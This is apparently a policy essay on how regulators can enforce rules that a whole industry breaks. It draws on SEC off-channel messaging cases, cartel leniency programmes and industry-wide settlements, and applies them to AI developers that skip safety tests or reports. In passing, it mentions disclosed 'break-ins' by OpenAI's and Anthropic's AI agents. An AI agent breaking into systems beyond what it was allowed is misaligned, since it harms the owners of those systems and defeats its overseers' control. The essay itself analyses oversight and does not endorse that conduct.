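Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted for many of the early cases but came to oppose them. In September 2024 they dissented from a settlement with Qatalyst Partners, which had been trying to solve the problem for at least 16 years. ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024) quotes them calling it "an industry-wide problem that we will not solve through enforcement". They doubted that firms could realistically comply, since even a firm with good policies can't read every employee's private phone.

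CFTC Commissioner Mersinger (2024) feared that the agency was treating everything as a business record (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Piper Sandler*). Another commissioner, Caroline Pham, objected in a statement published by the CFTC that the agency had no evidence that anyone had broken its own rules and was "double-dipping" on the SEC's case.

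The dissenters were right that a firm can't guarantee perfect compliance, but their argument is much weaker against JPMorgan, where supervisors were texting too. As the campaign continued, it increasingly reached firms that had made a real effort to comply. An agency that starts with the most serious cases should expect its support to weaken as it moves to less serious ones.

#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

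The SEC has brought no similar cases since the presidency changed hands in January 2025. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, had criticized the campaign, and in April 2026 the SEC (2026) said the 95 actions had identified no direct harm to investors and had been a misuse of its resources.

The SEC's recordkeeping rule did not change. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) describes a fraud case in which the SEC continued to press a recordkeeping charge against Arete, a brokerage firm. Arete argued that an industry-wide problem was a sign of unclear standards, not misconduct. In February 2026 the judge rejected this argument, writing that it could not be true that at some point "misconduct is excused simply because it recurs". The ruling is a useful precedent for enforcing a rule that every company has broken, though it comes from a single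 trial court.

The SEC also refused to reopen old settlements when several firms that had settled early asked for the better terms later firms had received (Holland & Knight, 2025). One of them, Apex Clearing, challenged the refusal in court and lost in the Fifth Circuit in August 2026 (*Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026). According to Mealey's *5th Circuit Finds SEC's Denial Of Settlement Modification Not Arbitrary* (2026), the judges accepted that Apex had stricter terms than later firms but held that this alone did not make the refusal arbitrary.

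These decisions protect past settlements, but they also give the next company a reason to delay. A firm that settled in 2022 paid in full, while one that the SEC had not reached by January 2025 probably paid nothing. An AI developer first in line to be charged could prolong its case until after an election for the same reason.

### Four possible first targets

| First target | Advantage | Drawback |
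|---|---|---|
| The worst offender | Companies have a reason to behave better than their rivals | The agency has to investigate everyone to find it |
| The largest company | Rivals can't dismiss the case as irrelevant to them | It can afford the longest fight, and most customers depend on it |
| The easiest case to prove | A quick win makes the next threat believable | The breach may be trivial, or the company unusually open |
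| A company chosen by lot | Nobody can accuse the agency of a grudge | Good behavior doesn't lower a company's risk |

JPMorgan was the largest American bank, its senior staff had broken the rule openly, and the SEC had evidence because the bank had failed to search personal phones in other investigations.

AI regulators may have to choose between these advantages. Among the disputes over safety frameworks, xAI's release of a model that exceeded the company's own numerical limit was the easiest violation to prove, but it happened before California's law took effect. The accusation against OpenAI concerned a law already in force but depended on how a disputed sentence was interpreted. For the break-ins by AI agents, the easiest developer to charge would be the one that had disclosed the most.

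A lottery can work as well as any other method if the agency holds it before the companies decide whether to comply. The draw ranks the companies, and the one at the top knows it will be charged if it breaks the rule. If the agency waits until all five have broken the rule, each will have made its decision facing only a 40% chance of being charged, which was too low to deter them.

The agency could also rank companies by their conduct. By AIAL's December count, Google was missing 14 summaries, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. If the Commission promised to charge the company with the most missing summaries on March 1, Google could drop below Anthropic by publishing nine. Anthropic would then have to publish at least two to drop below Google's remaining five. The companies could keep responding to each other this way until no summaries were missing. The Commission would have to check AIAL's count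 first, and it might prefer to rank by the share of models without a summary, since a company with many models has more chances to miss one.

Ranking by conduct is probably the best choice when the agency can measure the breach from outside. When it can't, as with skipped safety tests, it should start with the serious case it is most likely to win. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning against the worst offender and a 90% chance against a company that behaved almost as badly. With the $220 million fine, the expected penalties are $110 million and $198 million. A win would also make the other companies take the next accusation more seriously, while a loss might persuade all of them that the rule is unenforceable.

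### Whether the first company can complain

The first company charged will object that its rivals did the same thing. American courts have given this argument little weight. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Moog, a car parts maker, to stop charging competing customers different prices. Moog asked the courts to delay the order until its rivals were under similar ones, arguing that it would otherwise lose business to them. The Supreme Court refused. It held that the FTC should decide how to use its own money and staff, and that courts should interfere only if it clearly abused that discretion.

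The court reached a similar result in 1967, in *FTC v. Universal-Rundle*, a dispute over discounts on plumbing fixtures. But it added that the FTC could not arbitrarily destroy one of many violators in an industry. A temporary order or a moderate fine against one developer would be well within this limit, but a permanent ban on one of five developers that had all broken the same rule might exceed it.

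American constitutional law also forbids selective prosecution, though it is very hard to prove. Under *Wayte v. United States* (1985), a defendant has to show that the government left similar offenders alone and that it chose him for a forbidden reason, such as his race, his religion or something he had a constitutional right to say. David Wayte had written to officials that he would not register for the draft. The government charged him and other men who had reported themselves or been reported by others, out of hundreds of thousands who had not registered. The Supreme Court upheld his prosecution because he had not shown that the government charged him for protesting.

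In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants claiming selective prosecution to produce some evidence that the government had not prosecuted similar people before they could search the government's files for a motive. When every developer has broken the same rule, the first company charged can easily meet that requirement by pointing to the others. The dispute would then be about the government's reasons for choosing that company, so an agency should record those reasons before it files the charge.

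European law is much the same. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that nobody can rely on an unlawful act committed in favor of someone else. In a 1993 case about wood pulp producers, it used similar reasoning to hold that a company that had broken competition law could not escape a penalty just because another had not been fined. Google therefore couldn't defend a missing summary by pointing out that Anthropic's was missing too. Equal treatment still matters when the Commission sets fines. If it fined two developers for the same breach, it would have to justify fining one much more than the other.

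### Publishing the criteria before a quarrel

The legal rules let an agency charge almost any company first, a freedom that is useful to a well-meaning agency but open to abuse. Nobody could easily test the suspicion that the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic was retaliation, because the government had published no standard for choosing its target.

This suspicion weakens deterrence even if it is mistaken. If developers think the government will first charge whichever company has annoyed it, they will try to reduce their risk by withholding criticism, supporting the president's policies or accepting contracts they would otherwise refuse, rather than by running safety tests.

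Criteria published in advance let outsiders check the choice. If an agency has promised to start with the company that has the most missing documents, and then charges one with fewer, rival developers, journalists and judges can ask why. The criteria also help an honest official who wants to charge a company that has powerful friends, because she can show her superiors that the company ranks first under the published criteria.

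The SEC published something similar for the size of its penalties. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* lists six factors described by an SEC official, including the firm's size, how many of its employees had sent unrecorded messages, and what it had done to comply. None of these factors determined which firm the SEC would investigate first. In February 2026 the SEC revised its enforcement manual for the first time since 2017, and Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026) says the changes made the agency's procedures more consistent and transparent.

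Published criteria can still be unfair. An official with a grudge could choose a measure on which the disliked company scores worst, and companies can improve whatever the agency measures while neglecting everything else. It would help to publish the criteria before anyone knows the scores, have an outside body calculate the ranking, and require the agency to give written reasons whenever it departs from that ranking. The agency could also investigate a few companies chosen at random, so that a developer ranked as a low priority could not count on being left alone.

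## Rewarding the first company to come forward

An agency has to prove its case against whichever developer it charges first, and most of the evidence of a skipped safety test is inside the company. Antitrust agencies have the same problem with cartels, which meet in secret. Under a policy known as leniency, these agencies offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses and provides evidence against the others.

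### How leniency works

In the EU, a company gets immunity if it is the first to reveal a cartel and gives the European Commission enough evidence to investigate. It must also leave the cartel, unless the Commission asks it to stay for a while, and cooperate until the case ends. A company that forced others to join can't get immunity. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD, explains that the company has to find evidence of conduct that may be many years old and interview employees, including some who have left.

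Later applicants can still get a discount if their evidence adds something significant. The first of them gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the next 20% to 30%, and the rest up to 20%. Only one member can get full immunity, so a member that waits may lose its chance to a rival. If every member could get it, each could safely wait until inspectors arrived and then confess.

Suppose companies A and B fixed prices for years and have since stopped. If the agency proves it, each faces a $200 million fine and will also owe customers $60 million in damages. A company that confesses alone pays only the damages. If both confess, each is equally likely to be first, and the second gets 30% off its fine.

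| What the companies do | A's average cost if the chance of detection is 40% ($ million) | A's average cost if it is 10% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 104 | 26 |
| Only A confesses | 60 | 60 |
| Only B confesses | 260 | 260 |
| Both confess | 130 | 130 |

If the chance of detection is 40%, A does better to confess whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both confess, although each would have done better if both had stayed silent.

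With a 10% chance of detection, A does better to stay silent as long as B does. A would confess only if it thought B was more than about 21% likely to confess. So an agency that rarely catches cartels on its own can still get confessions if the members distrust each other. If they trust each other, the chance of detection would have to exceed 23%. Richard Powers, an official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said every leniency program needs severe sanctions, predictable policy and "a heightened fear of detection."

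Private suits make confession less attractive because immunity covers the fine but not the damages. American law lets the victims of a cartel claim three times their loss. If that raised the damages in the example to $180 million, and B was keeping the cartel secret, A would confess only if it saw more than a 47% chance of detection. Since 2004, a company granted immunity in the US has had to pay only the actual loss, which would lower the threshold to 16%. Lapenta notes that in the EU the company normally compensates only its own direct and indirect customers, unless the other cartel members can't fully compensate the remaining victims.

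### Three European cartels

The European Commission has used leniency against most of an industry at least three times in the past decade.

| Cartel | Total fines | Company with immunity | Fine it avoided | Reduction for the industry's importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks (2016 and 2017) | €3.8 billion | MAN | About €1.2 billion | None announced |
| Emissions-cleaning technology (2021) | €875 million | Daimler | About €727 million | None announced |
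| Vehicle recycling (2025) | €458 million | Mercedes-Benz | About €35 million | None announced |

From 1997 to 2011, six companies that made more than 90% of Europe's medium and heavy trucks coordinated their list prices, when they would introduce cleaner engines, and how they would pass the cost on to customers. MAN revealed the cartel. The European Commission's *Commission fines truck producers € 2.93 billion for participating in a cartel* (2016) reports fines of about €1,009 million for Daimler, €753 million for DAF, €670 million for Volvo/Renault and €495 million for Iveco, the four others that settled.

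Scania refused to settle. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced a fine of more than €880 million against the company in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on fining Scania for participating in trucks cartel* (2017). She said Scania got no reduction because it had not cooperated.

If anything, the truck makers' importance counted against them. The Commission considered their high combined market share when it set the fines, and Vestager mentioned trucks' vital role in Europe's economy when explaining why the cartel was unacceptable.

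Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group could have cleaned their diesel exhaust better than the law required. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, they agreed how large to make the tanks for the cleaning fluid and shared estimates of how much fluid cars would use, so none of them had to worry that a rival would sell a cleaner car. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reports that Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. This case was separate from the diesel defeat-device cases.

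All three companies qualified for a 20% reduction in fines because the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, not because German carmaking was important. BMW thought the reduction was too small for a company in "uncharted legal territory", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*.

For 15 years, 16 carmakers colluded to avoid paying the firms that dismantled old cars and agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled. Mercedes-Benz confessed in September 2019. Stellantis, Mitsubishi and Ford applied for leniency only after inspections in March 2022, according to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*. European Newsroom reports that Volkswagen received the largest fine, more than €127 million. The European Commission reduced some companies' fines because they had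 played a smaller part, and Renault's because it had asked to be exempt from the advertising agreement.

The Commission proposed more flexible carbon dioxide targets for carmakers on the same day it announced these fines. It was willing to help a struggling industry by openly changing a rule for the future, without forgiving a past breach.

Daimler, later renamed Mercedes-Benz, paid the largest fine in the truck case and confessed to the recycling cartel three years later. It may have learned from watching MAN pay nothing. But the three cases can't show whether leniency prevents cartels, because all of these companies began colluding long before the truck fines.

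### Whether leniency reduces the number of cartels

The US Justice Department made its leniency program much more generous in 1993, and the rate of applications rose twentyfold. Nobody can count hidden cartels, so *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) modeled how the number of discovered cartels should change. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should rise immediately. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should then fall because there are fewer to find.

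He tested the model on every American cartel prosecution over 20 years, and both predictions held. Discoveries jumped immediately after the change and then quickly fell to their earlier level. The jump remained after he accounted for the state of the economy, the antitrust division's budget and the size of its fines.

The jump in discoveries is good evidence that leniency improved detection. The later fall is weaker evidence of deterrence, because it could also mean that detection got worse. Suppose an agency finds 10% of 100 hidden cartels each year, and leniency raises the rate to 20%, so discoveries rise from 10 to 20. If discoveries later return to 10, deterrence may have halved the number of cartels, or the detection rate may have fallen back to 10%.

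An agency could start investigating less because confessions are easier to handle. Economists Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang found that leniency reduces the number of cartels if an agency keeps looking for them in other ways, but can increase it if the agency moves too many staff to cases that begin with a confession. As detection becomes less likely, companies also have less reason to confess.

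Something like this may have happened after 2015. Lapenta reports that by 2021 leniency applications had fallen 58% in OECD countries and 65% across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. They then partly recovered, and OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. But applications fell 20% in 2024, and the OECD's published yearly changes, which exclude the United States, imply a total that year about 37% below 2015. Applications to the European Commission, however, rose for the fourth year in a row in 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024*.

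Researchers have not settled why applications fell. The studies that Lapenta cites suggest that a high share of cartels still goes undetected, which casts doubt on the idea that there are fewer cartels to report. The growth of private suits in Europe probably discouraged some companies from applying, but it can't be the whole explanation, because applications also fell in the United States, which had not changed its rules on suits. Applications fell by 46% in 2020, when the pandemic stopped inspections.

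### When developers break a rule separately

Cartel members hold proof of each other's guilt. *Car industry settles competition law case*, from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, says the recycling agreement had a written text, which the carmakers mentioned in emails and minutes. In its invitation to one truck meeting, Scania told "every member of our group" to prepare properly. Any recipient could have given the invitation to the Commission.

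If AI developers agreed to skip a safety test, existing antitrust leniency could work just as well. The 2021 case suggests that even an agreement to do no more than the law required could be a cartel. But immunity from an antitrust fine would not automatically protect the developer from a fine under the AI Act.

If A and B had instead broken a safety rule separately, most of the pressure to confess would disappear, because B's confession would no longer prove A's guilt. A's chance of being punished might stay at 10%, and staying silent would still cost it only $26 million on average. Even if A knew that B was about to confess, confessing first would be worthwhile only if B's evidence would raise that chance above 50%.

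B's evidence might do that if B has hired A's former staff, or if the two share evaluators or suppliers. An outside evaluator that works for three developers can see that all three asked it to drop the same part of its evaluation. A company that rents out computing power may have records showing that a test scheduled for six weeks ran for two. Confidentiality agreements can keep these people and firms from speaking freely, but an agency can demand their records once it knows they exist.

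A confession can also show the agency how to investigate the other developers. If B explains that its staff recorded a shortened test as a "partial run", the agency can ask the other four for every partial run. It could grant immunity only to a developer that gives this kind of help, and just reduce the penalty for one that admits only its own breach.

Rewarding self-reporting has worked at least once outside cartel cases. During the SEC's campaign against unrecorded messages, Qatalyst paid no penalty because it had reported itself and cooperated. But by then the SEC had punished dozens of firms for the same practice, so the threat of a penalty was easy to believe.

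Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's penalty clause promises immunity to the first developer that confesses. Immunity would be worth little in California, because a developer that escapes a $1 million fine may lose more from the bad publicity. It would be worth much more in Europe, where the fines are far larger.

### Employees as a source of evidence

An employee can report a breach that only one company knows about, and doesn't need the company's permission. But employees may lose their jobs and seldom have all the records. Leniency gets the agency a company's full cooperation, but only when its directors think the company will be better off confessing.

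Workers at AI companies can report breaches confidentially through the AI Office's online tool. McNeil notes that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, so officials could use a tip to decide whom to interview and what to ask. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, but this protection may be hard to enforce for an engineer who works in San Francisco.

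SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish or silence them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what they have done about a report. Other employees, such as a programmer who notices a skipped test, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

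Neither SB 53 nor the AI Office's tool offers a reward. Britain's CMA pays up to £250,000 for information about a cartel, and Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* reviews proposals to pay the first company or manager that reports one. A fixed reward of that size would not persuade an engineer who expected to lose $5 million in unvested shares. A tenth of a €600 million fine might, but it could also tempt her to let a breach grow before reporting it, or to exaggerate. The agency could discourage delay by paying less for information she had held back, and discourage exaggeration by paying only for evidence that leads to a penalty.

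Whistleblower tips have started few antitrust cases so far. A law firm's survey, *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), found that whistleblowers prompted 3% of enforcement actions in 2025, leniency applicants 11% and complaints 32%. The origin of another 29% was unknown. The survey includes cases against single dominant companies, where leniency rarely applies, so it understates leniency's role against cartels.

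Employees can make a company more likely to confess even if they never report anything. If A's directors think their staff might talk, they may put the chance of detection at 30% instead of 10%. Above 23%, A does better to confess even if it trusts B completely.

### Immunity for the worst offender

Leniency rewards the first company to come forward, which may also be one of the most guilty. Daimler avoided a fine almost twice as large as the one BMW paid for the same agreement. In the truck case, the Commission gave up about €1.2 billion in fines from MAN but collected €3.8 billion from the others, and it might have collected nothing without MAN's evidence.

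Full immunity could even encourage companies to break a safety rule. In an earlier example, a developer gained $400 million by releasing a model a month early. If it could confess afterward and keep the money, it might plan the breach and the confession from the start. The agency should therefore waive only the fine and make the first company to come forward give up its gain.

Suppose a developer that confesses pays back the $400 million, while one that stays silent and is caught also pays the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion, for a total of $1.9 billion. Confessing costs less on average if the chance of being caught is above 21%. A developer that breaks the rules planning to confess still makes no profit, because it has to pay back what it gained.

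A developer that receives immunity from a fine should still have to fix the violation. If it admits skipping a test for biological weapons risk, it still has to run the test, and may have to withdraw the model until it does. An agency might refuse immunity to a developer that persuaded others to break the rule, though that developer probably has the best evidence against the others.

### Confessions that bring publicity and lawsuits

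Developers may stop reporting if every disclosure leads to bad headlines and lawsuits. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, the European Commission and the FTC demanded information from both companies, which may discourage other developers from reporting.

The evidence from antitrust is mixed on whether the risk of being sued by victims discourages companies from confessing. Lapenta describes a laboratory experiment in which groups of three could fix prices and then apply for leniency. Players applied less often when victims could sue, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mercedes-Benz confessed to the recycling cartel even though Europe already allowed such suits and immunity gave it little protection from them.

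EU law stops people who sue a cartel from obtaining the statement a company made when it applied for leniency. They can still use the Commission's final decision as proof that the cartel existed. A similar rule would suit AI, because a developer could admit a skipped test without giving plaintiffs a written confession, and anyone the model harmed could still claim compensation.

Keeping a confession secret is more dangerous with AI than with car recycling. The Commission issued its decision more than five years after Mercedes-Benz confessed, long after the agreement had ended. An AI model that missed a safety test may still be in use when its developer confesses. The agency could keep the confession confidential while it investigated the other developers, but it would have to tell customers at once which model was untested and what they should stop using it for.

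## Settling with the whole industry at once

An agency can offer immunity to the first company that reports a breach, or offer every violator the same settlement. Settling with all of them resolves more cases than the agency could take to court and makes the companies correct their conduct at about the same time. But terms mild enough for every company to accept may amount to a pardon.

### Setting a price that everyone will pay

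In the example with five developers and an agency that can finish two cases a year, each developer gained $100 million by breaking the rule, and the fine was $220 million. Suppose the agency offers to settle with each for $120 million. That is more than the breach was worth, so a developer that accepts loses money overall. A developer that refuses while the other four accept is certain to pay $220 million, so it should accept too.

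If all five refuse, however, the expected penalty for each is only $88 million, less than the price of settling. A developer does better to refuse if it expects at least three rivals to refuse. The agency can prevent mass refusal by ranking the developers in advance and promising to charge the two highest-ranked that refuse. If all five accept, the agency collects $600 million, compared with $440 million from winning two cases.

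Offering every company the same settlement makes most sense when the companies committed similar breaches, can stop them, and could otherwise spend years in court disputing an unclear rule. It makes less sense when one company behaved far worse than the others, because that company gets the biggest discount.

### Seven makers of truck engines

In 1997 the EPA tested a heavy truck engine and began an investigation that spread to most of the industry. According to the EPA, the engines' software kept emissions within the limit during the official 20-minute laboratory test, then changed the fuel injection timing in highway driving. The change saved fuel but raised nitrogen oxide emissions to as much as three times the limit.

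Seven manufacturers had sold about 1.3 million of these engines since 1987. Their share of the American market was 95% according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), and about 90% according to *Air Pollution* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

The manufacturers denied breaking the law, arguing that the regulations did not clearly prohibit what they had done. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reported that they felt betrayed by the EPA. But they needed an EPA certificate for every type of engine they sold, and without one they would have had to stop their assembly lines immediately. The EPA also had a reason to settle, because a shutdown would have left the country with almost no new heavy trucks.

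In October 1998 each company agreed to a separate consent decree, a settlement entered as a court order, with the same main terms. The companies admitted nothing and could keep selling their existing engines until October 1, 2002. In return, their new engines had to meet a stricter standard from that date, 15 months before the law required it. They also agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties, spend an estimated $850 million or more on cleaner engines, repairs and testing, and put $109.5 million into research and other projects to reduce pollution.

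| Company | Engines | Civil penalty ($ million) | Penalty per engine ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit Diesel | 430,000 | 12.5 | 29 |
| Cummins | 400,000 | 25 | 63 |
| Caterpillar | 320,000 | 25 | 78 |
| Mack and Renault | 90,000 | 13 | 144 |
| Navistar | 78,000 | 2.9 | 37 |
| Volvo | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |

The penalties were small and uneven. By GAO's figures, Detroit Diesel's engines caused 57% of the excess pollution, but the company paid 15% of the penalties. The companies' other commitments cost far more than the penalties, although some of that money went into engines they would have had to develop for 2004 anyway.

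Cummins paid about 27 times as much per vehicle in its 2024 settlement over pickup truck engines as it did in the first settlement. The first settlement evidently did not keep the company out of legal trouble permanently.

### What happened at the 2002 deadline

In early 2001 several of the manufacturers asked the EPA to postpone the deadline. In April Cummins announced that it would have a compliant engine on time, and Mack soon said the same. In June the EPA told all of the manufacturers that it would not postpone the deadline.

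Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to change their decrees, arguing that the EPA had raised its estimate of the compliance cost per engine from between $300 and $800 to $8,943. The judge refused in September 2002 (*United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc.*). The lower estimate was for improving an engine that already met the existing limit, while the higher one included removing the illegal software. The EPA calculated that the cost had risen by only 22% on a like-for-like basis. The decrees also ruled out technical or financial difficulty as an excuse.

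Cummins filed a brief against its two rivals because delaying the deadline would have penalized it for investing in a compliant engine. Because the companies shared a deadline, one of them had a reason to defend the rule against the others.

The decrees had a weakness, though, because a manufacturer that missed the deadline could keep selling old engines if it paid a penalty. It could also use credits for reducing emissions elsewhere, or for selling clean engines early. The penalty was calculated to make noncompliance cost as much as compliance, but truck companies doubted the new engines' reliability and preferred the old ones. GAO found that four manufacturers of the cleaner engines lost a combined 23% of the market between 1998 and September 2003. They lost it to two companies that postponed compliance and to one that had no early deadline, although other factors also contributed.

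Some truck companies also bought extra trucks with old engines before the deadline. The decrees prohibited marketing or stockpiling intended to get around the deadline, and the EPA demanded sales records to check for violations, according to ENR's *EPA Is Probing Whether Manufacturers Undercut Clean Engine Sales*.

The EPA had roughly estimated that two parts of the settlement would prevent 4 million tons of nitrogen oxide emissions, about a quarter of the excess that the engines had caused. The early standard would prevent 1 million tons, and adjusting the software on old engines during overhauls would prevent the other 3 million. GAO concluded that the decrees reduced pollution, but less and later than the EPA had expected. Truck companies had bought more old engines and were waiting longer to overhaul them. The government and the manufacturers also agreed to postpone on-road tests from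 2004 to 2007, even though these were the most direct check on the original offense.

Another preset penalty was much tougher. A Volvo subsidiary sold 8,364 model-year 2005 off-road engines that did not meet the early standard, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Volvo Powertrain Corp. Settlement*. A competing manufacturer alerted the government, which in 2008 demanded about $72 million, or $8,600 per engine, under a formula in the decree. That was 14 times Volvo's entire civil penalty in 1998.

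Volvo argued that the decree did not cover those engines, but it lost on appeal in *United States v. Volvo Powertrain Corp.* (2014, Justia). The judges upheld the penalty even though the government had offered no specific evidence that Volvo had gained a competitive advantage, Courthouse News reported. The formula spared the government from proving how much harm the breach had done, but the ruling still came about nine years after the model year in question.

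### 72 bond underwriters

American cities and school districts borrow money by issuing municipal bonds, which firms called underwriters sell to investors. The borrowers promise to keep publishing financial information, and when they borrow again they must disclose whether they kept that promise. Many falsely stated that they had, and the underwriters did not check properly.

In March 2014 the SEC offered lenient settlements to borrowers and underwriters that reported such statements from the previous five years. Bond Case Briefs' *36 Underwriters to Pay $9.3M to Settle Under SEC MCDC Program* (2015) gives the deadlines as September 10 for underwriters and December 1 for borrowers. An underwriter's fine depended on the number and size of the bond sales involved, up to a cap that varied with the firm's size. The highest cap was $500,000.

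The SEC (2015) announced the first 36 settlements, which averaged about $260,000, in June 2015. Another 22 followed that year and the last 14 in February 2016, for a total of 72 firms with about 96% of the market. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC Concludes Charges Against 14 Municipal Underwriters* (2016), the last group neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

The SEC could hardly have investigated thousands of bond sales that quickly by itself. The firms searched their own files because they could not be sure what the SEC or a borrower might find, and because they knew their penalties were capped. But a firm that had reached its cap paid nothing for further false statements, so the cap reduced penalties most for the worst offenders.

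Critics also complained that the SEC had not explained how serious a false statement had to be, so cautious firms reported trivial ones. An underwriter's report could also expose a borrower that had hoped to stay quiet. Casey reported in *MCDC's Appropriateness, Effect on Market Disclosure Debated* that a regulator and market participants were still arguing about the scheme's merits in May 2016. Bond Case Briefs' *MCDC Has Improved Disclosure But Issues Remain* (2016) reported that participants at another conference that year thought disclosure had improved. Their testimony is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a count of false statements before and after the scheme.

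### The bribery disclosures of the 1970s

The SEC had tried something similar 40 years earlier. The Watergate investigations revealed that American companies had made illegal political donations from secret funds, and the SEC found that some had used the same funds to bribe foreign officials. It then invited other companies to come forward. The SEC expected each company to stop the payments, have uninvolved people investigate them, and disclose the findings to shareholders. It did not promise immunity, but a company that did all this was less likely to face a lawsuit.

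More than 400 companies disclosed questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million. Over a hundred of the companies were among the country's 500 largest industrial firms.

Bribing a foreign official was not in itself a crime under American law at the time, so the SEC had relied on companies' duty to tell shareholders the truth. Congress learned from the disclosures how common the payments were and how companies hid them in their accounts. In 1977 it passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned the bribes and required publicly traded companies to keep accurate books. The lenient program thus helped produce a stricter law, but the government brought few cases under that law for more than 20 years, so the threat of punishment grew little at first.

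### Terms that keep a settlement from becoming a pardon

| Term | Engine makers | Bond underwriters | Foreign payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing date | October 2002 for cleaner engines | September 2014 for reporting | No fixed date |
| Threat to companies that refused | No certificate to sell engines | Less favorable treatment | An SEC lawsuit |
| Admission | None | None | Disclosure of the payments |
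| Outside checking | Monitors and extra emissions tests | Consultants to review procedures | Investigators not involved in the payments |
| Preset penalty for a later breach | Yes | No | No |

A closing date matters only if companies expect worse treatment after it. Orrick's *Another Round of Favorable SEC Settlements, But Only for Underwriters that Self-Reported* (2015) states that condition in its title. If an agency reopens the offer a year later, companies will wait for the next offer.

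Admissions are harder to get, because private plaintiffs can use them. An agency could ask a company to admit what it did without admitting that it broke the law. For example, a developer might confirm that it released a model on a certain date without a safety report. It could still argue in a private suit that it owed the plaintiff nothing, but it could not deny that the report was missing.

The engine decrees also show that a preset penalty has to cost more than compliance. The payment for missing the 2002 deadline matched the estimated cost of a compliant engine, and some companies treated it as the price of not complying. A penalty like Volvo's would have been much harder to treat that way.

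### A settlement for missing safety reports

Suppose a law requires a safety report with every new frontier model, and five developers have each failed to publish several. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, as in the EU. The enforcer could offer all five the terms below. The amounts are for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and the others would pay the same percentages.

| Date | What the developer must do | What it pays |
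|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Accept the offer, list every missing report and admit the facts | €20 million per report listed (0.1% of turnover) |
| June 1, 2027 | Publish all the missing reports | €2 million per report for each day it is late |
| September 1, 2027 | Let an outside auditor compare the reports with its test records | €100 million for each missing report it left off the list |
| Until March 1, 2030 | Publish a report with every new model | €200 million for each model released without one |

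A developer with four missing reports would pay €80 million to settle. If it refused, the enforcer could seek the maximum fine of €600 million, so settling is cheaper on average if the developer sees more than about a 13% chance of paying that much. But if it expects a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, or €60 million, it will refuse to settle even if that fine is certain.

A developer may also be tempted to list three reports instead of four. That would save it €20 million but risk a €100 million penalty, so it makes financial sense only if the auditor has less than a one-in-five chance of noticing. The developer might accept a higher chance of being caught if the fourth report would reveal a dangerous test result.

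The settlement could still fail after the five developers had signed. They might publish five pages of generalities by June 1 and claim to have complied, so the offer would have to specify which tests, results and dates each report must include. They might also release several models in February, before the stricter terms applied, much as truck companies stocked up on old engines. The enforcer could prevent this by applying the €200 million penalty to any model released after it announced the offer. A sixth developer that had not signed might gain customers while the others spent money on compliance, unless the enforcer held it to the same reporting rule.

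The settlement would be hardest to enforce if four of the five developers missed the June deadline, because the enforcer would again face a shared violation and pressure to grant an extension. In 2001 the EPA could refuse one partly because Cummins and Mack said they would be ready. An AI enforcer might not get that assurance from any developer, so the daily penalty should start automatically, and a court rather than the enforcer should decide whether anyone deserves more time.

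Finally, €20 million per report would be too little if publishing late had saved a developer €50 million in lawsuits.

### When competitors agree on safety terms

Developers that negotiate a common settlement may be accused of forming a cartel. On September 18, 2026, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The four want to represent subscribers nationwide.

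Much of their case concerns September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting.

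*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public support for an idea is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract or a shared timetable.

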